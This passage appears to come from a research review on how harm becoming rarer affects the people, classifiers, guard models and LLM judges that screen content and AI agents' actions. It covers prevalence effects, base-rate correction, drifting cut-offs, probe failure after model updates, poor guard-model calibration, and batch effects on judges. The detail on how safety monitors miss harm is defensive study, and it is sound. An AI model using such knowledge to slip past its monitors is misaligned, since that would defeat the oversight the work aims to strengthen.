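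Caruso and colleagues describe two experiments that fit the error-tracking half of this account. In 2012, Schwark and colleagues falsely told people that some of their correct "no" answers had been misses, and they became more willing to say "yes". In a simulated mammography task, Kunar and colleagues gave people summaries after each block that exaggerated their misses, which reversed the usual effect of rarity. In both experiments, people's beliefs about their errors shifted their criterion for saying "yes".

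However, the results also fit a simpler explanation, that people use feedback to estimate how common targets are. A reported miss implies there was one more target than the person had thought. If so, people don't need to balance anything, and someone who already knows the base rate should become stricter even without feedback.

The yes-counting half of the explanation has weaker support because it does not easily explain why Levari's students widened their concept of blue even after a warning. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people may fail to adjust properly for a change in the base rate even when they know about it. But people would also widen their concept if they compared each dot with recent ones, and feedback could override that tendency just as well. The experiment is strong evidence that feedback changes the direction of the shift, but much weaker evidence about why people widen their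 concepts without feedback.

### What people already know about rarity

The radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic, even though they did not learn the right answer after each mammogram there. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, attribute results like this to professionals' knowledge that disease is rare. They cite an earlier experiment by Trueblood's group, in which both novices and experts received no feedback but became stricter when the researchers told them the prevalence before each block.

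It is unclear why telling people the prevalence had this effect when warning Levari's students did not. The students heard only that blue dots would become less common, whereas Trueblood's participants were told the rate. The categories also differ, because a cell, unlike a purplish dot, has a correct classification. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) reports that expectations based on experience affect people's searches differently from expectations based on instructions.

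In the 2025 study, participants judged whether pictures of white blood cells showed blast cells, which are often a sign of leukaemia. Nobody told them how common blast cells were, and the share fell from 50% to 20%. The analysis included 25 novices and 21 professionals, most of them medical technologists. With feedback, both groups became stricter about calling a cell a blast cell, though the professionals shifted less. Without feedback, neither group's criterion changed significantly.

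The novices who started with feedback kept the strict standard they had learned after the feedback stopped, even though blast cells again made up half of the pictures. On a scale where zero is neutral, their average criterion was 0.83 over the first 60 of these trials and 0.91 over the last 60, showing no sign that they were adapting to the change.

Professionals who started without feedback were strict from the beginning, perhaps because abnormal cells are uncommon in their work. The amount of practice made no clear difference. Those who reviewed more than 1,000 blood smears a year and those who reviewed fewer than 500 both shifted with feedback, but each group had only nine people.

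Similar shifts in experts and novices can have different causes. Trueblood's group fitted a model in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough for one answer or the other. Novices mostly began closer to the more common answer, as if they had partly decided before looking. Experts changed more in how they weighed the evidence in the picture. This suggests that whether rarity changes only people's answers or also how they weigh evidence may depend on how experienced the reviewer is.

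The results for fingerprint comparison are much like those for blood cells. In *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, Growns and Kukucka (2021) had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints, of which 10%, 50% or 90% matched. People made more errors on whichever kind of pair was rare, but only if they received feedback. These participants were untrained novices, as Growns, Dunn and colleagues (2022) make clear in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, although Lyu and colleagues describe them as fingerprint examiners.

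The 2022 study tested both forensic science trainees and novices, and gave everyone feedback. Participants wrongly called 45% of non-matching pairs matches when those pairs made up half of the trials, and 70% when they made up only 10%. Trainees were as susceptible to this effect as novices. A false match is the more dangerous error for a real suspect because it can implicate an innocent person.

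Without feedback, results vary more from task to task. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe review three experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same person. When targets were rare, the criterion loosened in one experiment, shifted slightly in that direction in another, and did not change significantly in the third. In visual search, Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every trial increased the shift towards strictness, but searches without feedback have not reliably produced widening.

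People widen their concepts most consistently when there is no clear standard for the right answer, as with colours and research ethics. Much of harm labelling also lacks a clear standard. A rule against "demeaning" language leaves far more to the rater's judgment than a rule against posting credit card numbers, which is closer to looking for a gun in a bag. If the pattern carries over, moderators who get no feedback would be more likely to widen the rule on demeaning language than the one on credit card numbers.

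### Giving up the search

People who search for rare targets may also stop looking sooner. Wolfe and Van Wert proposed in 2010 that a searcher has two thresholds, one for how much evidence is needed to call an item a target and one for how long to look before answering "no". If both change when targets are rare, people miss some targets because they see and dismiss them, and others because they stop before reaching them. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) rejects early stopping as an explanation for the misses in dynamic search.

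Haste may contribute to missing rare targets even when there is only one item to look at. With feedback, Lyu and colleagues' participants answered 31 milliseconds faster when blue dots were rare, and 57 milliseconds faster when rounded shapes were rare. They also sometimes said "no" to the clearest targets, which a modest change in criterion would not explain. Slips of the finger are unlikely to have caused these errors, because people who had not yet received feedback did not make them.

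A moderator can easily read all of a two-line post, but someone checking a long record of an AI agent's actions could stop before reaching the one harmful step. Lowering the threshold for calling a step harmful would not catch a step the reviewer never read. When reviewers judge a fixed set of items again, new misses on obvious cases would suggest hurried or incomplete reading, while new misses only on borderline cases would suggest a stricter criterion for harm.

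### What safety reviewers hear back

None of these experiments tested content moderators or people who review AI systems, so what follows is a prediction. The reviewer in the opening case, who checks the monitor's flags, is in much the same position as Wolfe's volunteers in 2005, because harmful messages fall from 48% of the reviewer's queue to 0.9%. If the reviewer missed rare targets as often as those volunteers did, he or she would dismiss as false alarms 27 of the 90 harmful messages that the monitor caught in December. At the volunteers' miss rate for common targets, the number would be about six.

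The reviewer might also have the wrong base rate in mind. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe note that in many large hospitals an automated analyser screens blood samples first, so the technologist sees a much higher share of abnormal cells than there is in the population. Similarly, in the opening case, only 1% of all messages are harmful, but nearly half of the flagged messages in the January queue are. A reviewer who applies the 1% figure to the queue will be far too quick to dismiss flags.

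Reviewers also get different feedback on their decisions. Some may get a prompt answer from a senior colleague, while others hear only about disputed decisions. The table shows which way reviewers' judgments are most likely to shift under several arrangements when harm becomes rare.

| What the reviewer learns | Predicted criterion | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer, at once, for every item | Stricter | Experiments on colours, shapes, cells and fingerprints |
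| Nothing, with no idea how common harm is | Looser or unchanged | Looser for colours and shapes, unchanged for cells |
| Nothing, but the reviewer knows that harm is rare | Probably stricter | Mammograms and blood cells, but not Levari's dots |
| Only successful appeals against removals | Stricter | Inference from error tracking |
| Only complaints about harm that got through | Looser | Experiments with exaggerated misses |
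| An occasional summary score | Unclear | Six comparisons from one publication, with no reliable effect |

Appeals give one-sided feedback. An author whose post stays up has nothing to appeal, so a moderator who hears only about successful appeals learns of false alarms but not misses. Even a moderator who makes the two errors equally often would seem, from this feedback, to be removing too much. Complaints about harmful posts that stayed up have the opposite bias, and a single notorious case could have the same effect as the exaggerated misses in the mammography task.

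Delay could weaken these effects of feedback. Lyu and colleagues say nobody knew how delayed or incomplete feedback would affect the criterion, and Caruso and colleagues found too few studies of end-of-block feedback to settle the question. Caruso and colleagues also cite evidence that delay disrupts the learning people do without noticing but leaves deliberate learning intact. If the low-prevalence effect depends on unnoticed learning, an appeal decided two weeks later might change a moderator's standard only if the moderator consciously decides to be more lenient.

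Red-team graders assess a model's answers to deliberate attacks. If their only feedback is how often they agree with one another, they could all widen their concept of harm together as the model improves and its bad answers become milder, and their agreement would remain high. A lead grader who rules on every answer would provide firmer feedback. Lyu and colleagues found that people without feedback each put the edge of "blue" in a different place, while people with feedback moved towards the line that the experimenters had drawn. For harm, the lead grader would draw that line. But a lead grader who reads the same answers all day, with nobody to correct them, may also widen their concept of harm, and would then teach the wider standard to everyone else.

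## Trained classifiers: fixed boundaries, calibration and thresholds

Engineers usually freeze a classifier's parameters after training, and from then on it keeps no record of the posts it has processed. If it scores one post at a time, each score depends only on that post, so a post that scores 0.62 when 1% of posts are harmful also scores 0.62 when 0.01% are. Such a classifier cannot widen its concept of harm by itself, however rare harm becomes.

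A classifier's scores can differ slightly between machines because processors round numbers differently. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) ran the same language model on two types of graphics processor. The model's internal values matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they checked. Yet classifiers that read those values flagged harmless prompts at almost the same rate on both processors, with the ratio of the two rates between 0.9995 and 1.0029.

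The classifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate also stay the same under label shift, when only the proportion of harmful items changes. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives a short proof. The classifier's verdict depends only on an item's content, and harmful items as a group have the same mix of content as before, so the classifier flags the same share of them. The same reasoning applies to harmless items. Precision still falls as harm becomes rarer.

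Because a trained classifier's boundary is fixed, a change in its flag rate is easier to interpret than a change in a person's. Lipton and colleagues imagine a pneumonia detector that for months reports the disease in about 0.1% of chest X-rays, then suddenly in 5%. Since the detector is frozen, the X-rays must have changed.

### Correcting a probability for a new base rate

Many classifiers output a number between 0 and 1, which engineers read as the probability that an item is harmful. The classifier is calibrated if 90% of the items it scores at 0.90 are harmful, and likewise for every other score. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) notes that calibration is always relative to a particular set of items. In general, a classifier can't be well calibrated at two different base rates.

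Suppose that half of the training items were harmful and that the classifier is perfectly calibrated on them. Bayes' rule is simplest in terms of odds:

odds that this item is harmful = odds of harm in the stream × likelihood ratio.

Under label shift, the likelihood ratio (how common such an item is among harmful items compared with harmless ones) is the same in training and in use, so only the odds of harm in the stream change. If π is the base rate in training, π′ the new base rate, s the original score and s′ the corrected one, then

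s′/(1 − s′) = s/(1 − s) × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)].

A score of 0.90 means odds of 9 to 1. The odds of harm were 1 to 1 in training, and at a base rate of 1% they are 1 to 99. The corrected odds are therefore 9 to 99, or 1 to 11, which is a probability of about 0.08. An item with a true 50% chance of being harmful has an original score of 0.99 at this base rate and 0.9999 at a base rate of 0.01%.

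The correction doesn't change the order of the items, so it affects which ones are flagged only through the cut-off. Suppose a team flags items that score at least 0.5 and keeps that cut-off after correcting the scores. At a base rate of 1%, an item then needs an original score of at least 0.99 to be flagged. If the classifier's d′ is 2, it now flags about 10% of harmful items instead of 84%, and about 0.05% of harmless items instead of 16%. The corrected probabilities are right, but using a cut-off of 0.5 means treating a miss as no worse than a false alarm.

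### Estimating the new base rate without labels

This correction requires the new base rate, but the items in a live stream are unlabelled. Engineers can estimate the rate from the classifier's own output in two main ways.

One way starts from the share of items flagged, r. If the classifier flags a share H of harmful items and F of harmless ones, then r = Hπ′ + F(1 − π′), and so

π′ = (r − F)/(H − F).

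Engineers measure H and F on old labelled data and r on the new stream. Lipton and colleagues extend this to any number of categories with a confusion matrix, a table of how often the classifier gives each verdict to each kind of item. The method works even if the classifier is biased or badly calibrated, as long as its verdicts distinguish the categories at all. More data and a better classifier make the estimate more accurate.

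This estimate is much less useful when harm is very rare. In December, the monitor in the opening case raised about 10,000 false alarms, while only 100 messages were harmful. Chance alone would move the number of false alarms up or down by about 100. Even if the team knows H and F exactly, its estimate of the number of harmful messages will be 100, give or take about 112. If F has risen unnoticed from 1.0% to 1.1%, the estimate will be more than 1,200.

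The other way uses the scores themselves. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) applies expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical procedure. It begins with the training base rate as its guess and corrects every score in the new data for that guess. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess, and the two steps repeat until the guess stops changing. In the paper's first experiment, five rounds were always enough.

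Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data with two equally common classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. When one class made up 10% of cases, the average estimate of its share was 14.7% using expectation-maximisation and 18.1% using the confusion matrix. When the true share was 20%, the estimates were 21.4% and 24.2%. Saerens and colleagues suggest that training on equally common classes biased the network towards 50%.

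Even these rough estimates improved accuracy. At a true share of 10%, the network classified 90.1% of cases correctly without correction, 93.6% with the expectation-maximisation estimate and 94.0% with the true share. But 10% was the lowest share tested, and an estimate nearly five percentage points too high would be useless for a harm with a true rate of 0.01%.

Both methods assume label shift, and they fail when the harms themselves change. Suppose that 90% of harmful messages are threats, of which the classifier flags 95%, and 10% are scams, of which it flags 45%, so that it flags 90% of harmful messages overall. If the mix reverses and scams make up 90% of harm, the classifier flags only 50% of harmful messages, although it handles each message as before. If 1% of messages are still harmful and F is 1%, the formula gives a base rate of about 0.55%. A team that corrected its scores for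 this false decline would miss even more scams.

González and colleagues tested existing methods for estimating base rates under several kinds of change. Many that had worked under label shift did not work under other changes, and none worked under all of them. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* partly addresses this by dividing each class into subclasses and assuming that only the subclasses' proportions change. This method could handle scams becoming more common relative to threats, but not a new type of scam.

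### Cut-offs that depend on the stream

A team can widen what a frozen classifier flags by moving the cut-off. This may happen unintentionally, because many rules for choosing a cut-off depend on which items are in the stream.

A fixed review quota lowers the cut-off score for review as harmful items become rarer. Suppose a platform receives a million items a month and its staff always review the 1% with the highest scores. Harmless items score 0 on average and harmful items score 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. At a base rate of 1%, the cut-off is about 2.46, and the 10,000 reviewed items include about 3,200 harmful and 6,800 harmless ones. At a base rate of 0.01%, only 100 of the million items are harmful. The cut-off has to fall to about 2.33 to fill the quota, and about 9,960 of the reviewed items are harmless. Items that score between 2.33 and 2.46 used to pass and now go to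 review.

Other rules move the cut-off differently. In the table, each rule gives the same cut-off of 2.46 when the base rate is 1%.

| Rule | Cut-off at a base rate of 0.01% | Harmful items flagged, out of 100 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the same score | 2.46 | 32 | None |
| Flag 0.69% of harmless items | 2.46 | 32 | None |
| Flag the top 1% of all items | 2.33 | 37 | Widening |
| Flag items at least 16% likely to be harmful | 4.77 | Fewer than 1 | Narrowing |
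| Keep precision at 32% | 5.0 | Fewer than 1 | Narrowing |

The two narrowing rules are far more drastic than the quota. A team that requires a fixed precision will miss almost all harm once harm is rare enough, unless its classifier is much better than this one.

With a 1% quota, the cut-off cannot fall below 2.33, even if harm disappears completely, because the top 1% of harmless items begins there. The cut-off falls further when harm was once more common than the quota. At a base rate of 5%, it would have been about 2.95, and the staff would have reviewed only about 1,500 harmless items.

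This widening may be sensible for a team with reviewers to spare, because the staff read the same number of items as before and find 37% of the harm instead of 32%. It becomes a problem if the platform automatically hides everything in the top 1%, or if someone treats the size of the queue as a measure of harm, since the queue would contain 10,000 items every month no matter how much harm there was.

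*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that deployers choose cut-offs to match their review capacity, not to reach a target precision. It sets the cut-off from the scores of harmless records alone, so the false-positive rate stays the same whatever the base rate. When harm is very rare, this rule gives nearly the same cut-off as flagging a fixed share of all items, because nearly all flagged items are harmless. The difference between the two rules matters while harm is falling from a level comparable to that share.

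Some teams adjust the scores themselves to suit the stream. One method, batch calibration, divides the probability of each verdict by that verdict's average probability over a batch of unlabelled items, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested it on guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe.

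As a side effect, the adjustment makes an item count as unsafe whenever its original score is higher than the batch average. An item that scores 0.30 passes in a batch that averages 0.50, but in a mostly harmless batch that averages 0.05, its adjusted score is 0.89 and the system flags it. The boundary moves with the batch average, much as some psychologists propose that it does in people.

Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, although they did not vary the base rate. On prompts, batch calibration worsened the average calibration of all six guard models tested. On one set of harmful requests, it raised the calibration error of the guard model WildGuard from 6.3% to 30.6%. A batch full of harm has a high average harm score, so the adjustment makes each harmful item look safer. Liu and colleagues suspect that label shift in the test sets explains the method's poor results.

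### Updates to the underlying model

A frozen classifier may depend on another model that is not frozen. For example, an activation probe is a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the internal values the model computes as it processes a prompt. When the developer updates the language model, the probe receives different activations for the same prompt.

Shire and Kim trained probes to detect harmful prompts and set each cut-off to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced the underlying model with a newer or further-trained version without changing the probe or the cut-off. In the first of two sets of tests, the false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of nine cases. In the second, which used different kinds of updates and a different input format, the rate at least doubled in two of nine cases and fell by more than half in one.

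The most extreme case was the change from the base version of Mistral-7B to the version trained to follow instructions. The share of prompts the probe flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12% for harmless prompts and from 40% to 79% for harmful ones. AUROC, which depends only on how the scores rank the prompts, fell by 0.0058. The update had raised most of the scores together, so many more prompts crossed the cut-off while their order barely changed.

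This is widening, but the base rate did not cause it, because the test prompts were the same before and after the update. A company that updated its model while harm was declining could easily confuse the effect of the update with the effect of the decline.

The repair can make the probe depend on the base rate again. Shire and Kim's simplest fix, resetting the cut-off on stored harmless prompts, returned the average false-positive rate to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Another fix recomputes the averages and standard deviations used to scale the probe's inputs, but they found this valid only when the new prompts have the same mix of harmful and harmless as those used to set the original scale.

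An example with a single input shows why. Suppose the scale was originally set on data that was half harmful, with harmless values centred on 0 and harmful values on 2. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.41, so a cut-off at 2.33 is 0.94 standard deviations above the average. When the scale is recomputed on live traffic with 1% harm, the average falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 1.02. A cut-off 0.94 standard deviations above the average is now at 0.98, so more harmless items exceed it and the false-positive rate rises from 1% to about 16%.

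### How well calibrated guard models are

Guard models are often badly calibrated even before the base rate changes. Researchers usually measure this with expected calibration error (ECE). They group verdicts by the model's confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. An ECE of 10% means that confidence differs from accuracy by 10 percentage points on average.

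Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on public benchmarks. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for judging prompts and 11.4% for judging answers. Several models gave most of their verdicts with more than 90% confidence, and this confidence was often misplaced. Calibration also depended on which chatbot wrote the answers. Llama Guard 2's ECE was 5.8% on answers from Qwen and 39.4% on answers from Zephyr.

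More recent models still have the problem. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own guard model, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others on seven data sets held out from its training. The table gives ECE for five of the models on three of the data sets, and each model's average over all seven.

| Guard model | XSTest answers | OpenAI Moderation | PHTest (all harmless) | Average of seven |
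|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 1.9% | 16.0% | 15.1% | 8.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2.5% | 7.1% | 7.5% | 9.5% |
| WildGuard 7B | 2.1% | 20.6% | 23.8% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 3.2% | 26.9% | 23.5% | 13.8% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 3.3% | 27.3% | 65.4% | 25.8% |

Qwen3Guard 8B was the best of the thirteen at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, but seven others had a lower average ECE. A team could therefore be right to trust its ranking and still badly misjudge how likely an item with a score of 0.9 is to be unsafe.

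The PHTest column isn't a clean test of a base rate of zero, because its harmless prompts are also unusual. They are questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. The other data sets also differ in subject and labelling rules. The figures show that calibration on one data set is a poor guide to calibration on another, but they can't isolate the effect of the base rate.

LLaDA-Guard is a good candidate for the base-rate correction because its score estimates the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain a text. By default, it flags texts that score above zero, which assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If 1% of texts are unsafe, the equivalent cut-off is ln 99, or about 4.6. Lek and colleagues note that the real proportions are often unknown.

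Adding a second model to judge the guard's reliability has not solved the problem. *CorrectGuard* (2026) trained models to estimate whether a guardrail's verdict was correct and tested them on 13 held-out data sets. The models ranked verdicts well, but even the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) was about 21%. *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (2026), a study of data extraction from police crash reports, warns that a recalibration fitted at one base rate would fail at a different one.

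Guard models can be well calibrated in some conditions. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 4.3% for a guard model that outputs only a label. Temperature scaling, which uses a single adjustment to make all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme, lowered it to 1.5%. But a guard that reasoned before answering gave 99.8% of items a score of almost exactly 0 or 1, which left almost no cut-offs to choose from. When false alarms were limited to 1% of harmless items, this guard kept only about a tenth of its sensitivity.

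Poor calibration also makes it hard to reuse a threshold in a different setting. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (2026) tested whether thresholds on safety data sets kept risk within a chosen budget. With simple thresholds, risk exceeded the budget in 42% of settings, in one case reaching 60.9% against a budget of 15%. In others, the thresholds were stricter than necessary. A statistical procedure for choosing thresholds can guarantee with high probability that risk stays within the budget, but at a budget of 5% it could certify only 21.3% of the policies.

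### A network with a memory

Classifiers that remember earlier items might behave more like people. Albrecht and Spektor tested this with a long short-term memory network, a neural network that carries information from one input to the next. The network read five numbers between 0 and 1 and classified the last one as low or high. They trained it on 1,000 labelled examples. The numbers were evenly spread in the first half of training, and 90% were below 0.5 in the second half.

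Albrecht and Spektor then tested the network on data in which high numbers were rare. When it called a number high, it was right 99% of the time, but it found only 61% of the numbers that counted as high. They concluded that its boundary had shifted in favour of the common category, the opposite of what Levari's students did.

The boundary may hardly have moved, however. The simulation assigned labels partly at random near the midpoint, so some numbers just below 0.5 were labelled "high". Under that rule, about 155 of the 999 test items should be labelled high, and the paper reports 161. Labelling only numbers above 0.5 as high would have given about 100. A boundary fixed at exactly 0.5 would therefore find only about 60% of the items labelled high, which is close to the figure the paper reports. The network clearly did not widen the rare category, but the evidence that it narrowed the category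 is weak.

Albrecht and Spektor also describe the network as "trained with and evaluated without feedback" and compare this to the experiments on people. The comparison doesn't hold for the training, because the network received the correct label for every example and the training procedure adjusted it to reduce its errors. In that respect, it is more like the people in Lyu's experiments who got feedback and became stricter than like Levari's students, who got no feedback.

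The network also had only one hidden unit to carry information forward. Albrecht and Spektor report that larger versions gave similar results, so size may not have been the main limit. The correct label depended only on the last number, so a network of any size could do the task without using the other four. Large language models, by contrast, learn mainly by predicting the next word from the words before it, which rewards them for using earlier text.

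## LLM judges: how the other items in view change a verdict

An LLM judge's parameters are usually fixed, like a frozen classifier's, but its verdict depends on everything in its prompt. How engineers present the items therefore determines whether a change in the base rate can affect the verdict.

In the simplest setup, an LLM judge receives each item in a fresh prompt that contains only that item and the instructions. A falling base rate therefore cannot change the verdict on a borderline comment unless someone adds information about the rest of the stream, for example by including recent cases in the instructions.

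Many teams instead put a batch of items into one prompt and ask for a list of verdicts, which saves money because the instructions are sent only once. Xie and Alanwar note that Anthropic recommends this for moderation that doesn't need to happen in real time. They also cite a 2026 study by Pipal and colleagues, in which batching cut token costs by more than 80% and accuracy by less than two percentage points. A language model writes its verdicts in order, so by the time it writes the twelfth, it has processed every item in the batch and its own first eleven verdicts.

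In a running conversation, items arrive one at a time, and the earlier items and answers stay in the model's context. A judge that checks a software agent's actions step by step might work this way.

The other items in a batch or conversation could shift a judge's verdict in either direction. With a contrast effect, the verdict moves away from the surrounding items. A borderline comment looks worse among harmless ones, so the judge's concept of harm widens as harm becomes rare, as happened with the people who judged dots without feedback. With an assimilation effect, the verdict moves towards the surrounding items, so the same comment looks milder and the concept narrows.

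Only items in view can have this effect, which limits how much a falling base rate can change verdicts. Suppose a borderline message shares a prompt with 24 others picked at random from the stream. All 24 are harmless 79% of the time at a base rate of 1%, and 99.8% of the time at 0.01%. In the opening case, then, most batches would already have contained no harm in January, and the hundredfold fall would remove harmful messages from only about one batch in five.

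An LLM judge that re-checks the monitor's flags is much more exposed to the drop in harmful messages. About 11 of the other 24 messages in its prompt would be harmful in January, and usually none would be in December.

### The same comments in new batches

In Xie and Alanwar's random-batch experiment, each model judged every item alone and in three different sets of batches of 25. In the harm task, the models rated social media comments from 0 (safe) to 4 (dangerous), and a rating of 2 or above counted as a flag. In the other two tasks, they marked short science answers and guessed a review's star rating from its text.

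The table compares the effect of a new random batch with the largest effect of a trivial change, such as renaming the labels or rewording the instruction.

| Task and models | Decisions changed by a new batch | Decisions changed by a trivial change |
|---|---|---|
| Harm, five models with 4–9 billion parameters | 13–16% | 4–7% |
| Harm, four models with 14–32 billion parameters | 8–15% | 3–6% |
| Marking, five smaller models | 11–22% | 4–8% |
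| Marking, four larger models | 6–11% | 2–5% |
| Star ratings, five smaller models | 3–4% | 1–2% |

Star ratings were the easiest task, and few reviews were close to the line between three and four stars. The batch has a large effect when the right answer is debatable, as it often is for harm.

A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its verdict will change when other items are in view. One of the smaller models marked a student's answer correct with a probability of 0.97 when it judged the answer alone. In one random batch, it marked the same answer partly correct with a probability of 1.00, and in another it marked it correct again. In the harm and marking tasks, decisions that were low-confidence when the model judged the item alone changed between batches 14–38% of the time, while high-confidence ones changed 6–21% of the time.

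Smaller batches help only a little. With five items per prompt, 9–16% of the model's decisions on these two tasks differed from its decisions on single items, compared with 12–23% with 50 items.

A new random batch changes which other items are in the prompt, their order, and the position of the item being judged. Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by changing some and holding the others fixed. The order of the other items accounted for 42–69% of the variation between batches, and the judged item's own position for 9–32%. The choice of other items accounted for only 11–22% in their most precise test.

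A change in the base rate acts mainly by changing which items share a batch. The last figure is only weak evidence that this effect is small, because it comes from random batches. If half of all comments were harmful, a comment would have between 7 and 17 harmful neighbours out of 24 in about 98% of random batches. It would almost never have none, although that is the normal case when harm is rare.

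### Small shifts in score, many changed verdicts

It may seem odd that a new batch can change one verdict in seven while AUROC hardly moves. Xie and Alanwar explain this with a model in which each item has a normally distributed score and the judge flags every score above a threshold. Let D be the share of the variation in scores that comes from the batch, not from the items themselves. If D is small and the judge flags half of all items, then

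share of verdicts that differ between two batches ≈ √(2D)/π.

About 4.5% of verdicts change when D is 1%, and about 14% change when D is 10%. The share grows roughly as √D because a new batch typically moves a score by a distance proportional to √D, and a verdict changes only if the score was within roughly that distance of the threshold. The loss of AUROC is proportional to D itself, so it is much smaller.

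When the threshold is h standard deviations above the average, the formula has a further factor, e^(−h²/2). A judge that flags only 1% of items has a threshold of 2.33 standard deviations. If D is still 1%, about 0.3% of all verdicts change between two batches. Half of these changes are flags that disappear, so about 15% of the judge's flags would be on different items. For a judge that flags half of all items, only 4.5% of flags would be on different items.

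### What voting leaves

An obvious response is to judge each item several times and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar first tried this by shuffling the order of items within each batch. Voting over nine orders took nine times as many judging runs and left 52–60% of the disagreement between two sets of batches.

Voting over different orders of a batch cannot remove the effect of which items are in it, because the items stay the same, and it reduces the effect of order only slowly as votes are added. Averaging scores over nine independent contexts divides the variance the contexts add by nine, but divides the number of changed verdicts only by about three, because that number scales with the square root of the variance. A majority vote reduces changed verdicts less than averaging does, because it ignores how far each score was from the threshold.

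Voting over different batches does vary the other items the model sees. On the harm and marking tasks, a single batch gave 11–20% of items a different verdict from the one they got alone, and the majority over 15 random batches still differed for 8–18%. The vote had settled on the model's usual verdict in a batch, which can differ from its verdict on the item alone. Neither verdict is automatically right. Where the two differed, the batched majority matched the human label more than half the time in four of the ten combinations of model and task.

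Voting is even less suited to a change in the base rate. If harm becomes rare throughout the stream, all 15 batches will be mostly harmless, and any shift this causes in the verdicts will remain after the vote.

### Fewer flags in batches

Batching changed some models' overall flag rates as well as their verdicts on individual comments. Gemma-4, one of the smaller models, flagged 49% of comments when it judged them one at a time and 31% of the same comments when it judged them in batches.

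The share of verdicts that changed and the change in the share flagged together show how many verdicts changed in each direction. For Gemma-4, 19.7% of verdicts changed between the two set-ups and the share flagged fell by 18 percentage points, so about 19% of comments went from flag to pass and only about 1% went from pass to flag. The table gives these results for eight of the nine models. Because the flagged shares are rounded, the last two columns could be off by about half a percentage point.

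| Model | Flagged alone | Flagged in batches | Flag to pass | Pass to flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| GLM-4 (9B) | 48% | 48% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| Granite (8B) | 59% | 43% | 17.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-4 (small) | 49% | 31% | 18.9% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62% | 61% | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64% | 50% | 15.5% | 1.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 54% | 45% | 9.9% | 0.9% |
| GLM-4-32B | 66% | 49% | 17.5% | 0.5% |

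Five of the eight models narrowed their concept of harm when they judged comments in batches, and almost none of their verdicts changed from harmless to harmful. The other three changed many verdicts in both directions. Xie and Alanwar also cite Matter and colleagues' 2024 study of violent speech in online incel communities, in which GPT-4 applied the violence label less often in larger batches.

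Rarity did not cause this narrowing, because both set-ups used the same comments and the batches were random. The narrowing could still mislead a team that starts batching to save money while harm is falling. With Gemma-4, switching to batches would by itself cut flags on a stream like this one by more than a third.

The shift also varied by subject. In an earlier run with a different sample, Gemma-4 flagged 58% of comments about race when it judged them alone and 35% when it judged them in batches, while GLM-4 flagged 49% alone and 55% in batches. A platform that replaced one judge with the other could see its apparent trend in racial abuse reverse.

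### Earlier texts and earlier verdicts

The other items in a batch can influence a verdict through their text or through the verdicts the model has already given them. To separate the two effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped a model just before it judged a comment, edited part of what it had in view, and let it continue. Replacing only the earlier verdicts with those from another batch changed 11–23% of harm decisions, while replacing only the text of the other comments changed 13–20%.

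The content of the earlier verdicts affected decisions, not just their presence. Lowering each earlier harm verdict by one level changed 8–38% of decisions, and setting them all to the lowest level changed 25–69%. Xie and Alanwar give little weight to the second edit because the models would not have produced such a list for those comments. But a stream with almost no harm would naturally produce such a list, and its texts would be harmless too. Xie and Alanwar report how many decisions each edit changed but not in which direction, so the results do not show whether a run of "safe" verdicts makes the next "safe" more likely.

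Xie and Alanwar cite a 2021 study by Zhao and colleagues in which language models saw a few labelled examples before each question. The models' answers leaned towards the most common and most recent labels, which is assimilation. If a judge's own earlier verdicts affected it in the same way, it would narrow its concept of harm when most of the items it sees are harmless.

The texts may push the other way. In *AI can be cognitively biased* (2024), Chen, Liu and colleagues asked language models to rate how relevant each document in a series was to a search query. According to Xie and Alanwar, the study put relevant or irrelevant documents before a fixed set of target documents and found a contrast effect called threshold priming, in which the models rated the targets lower after relevant documents. If the same happens with harm, a judge that has just read a run of harmless comments will flag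 milder ones, widening its concept of harm. But the effect may not carry over, because relevance is a matter of degree that invites comparison between documents, whereas a harm policy is supposed to apply to each comment separately.

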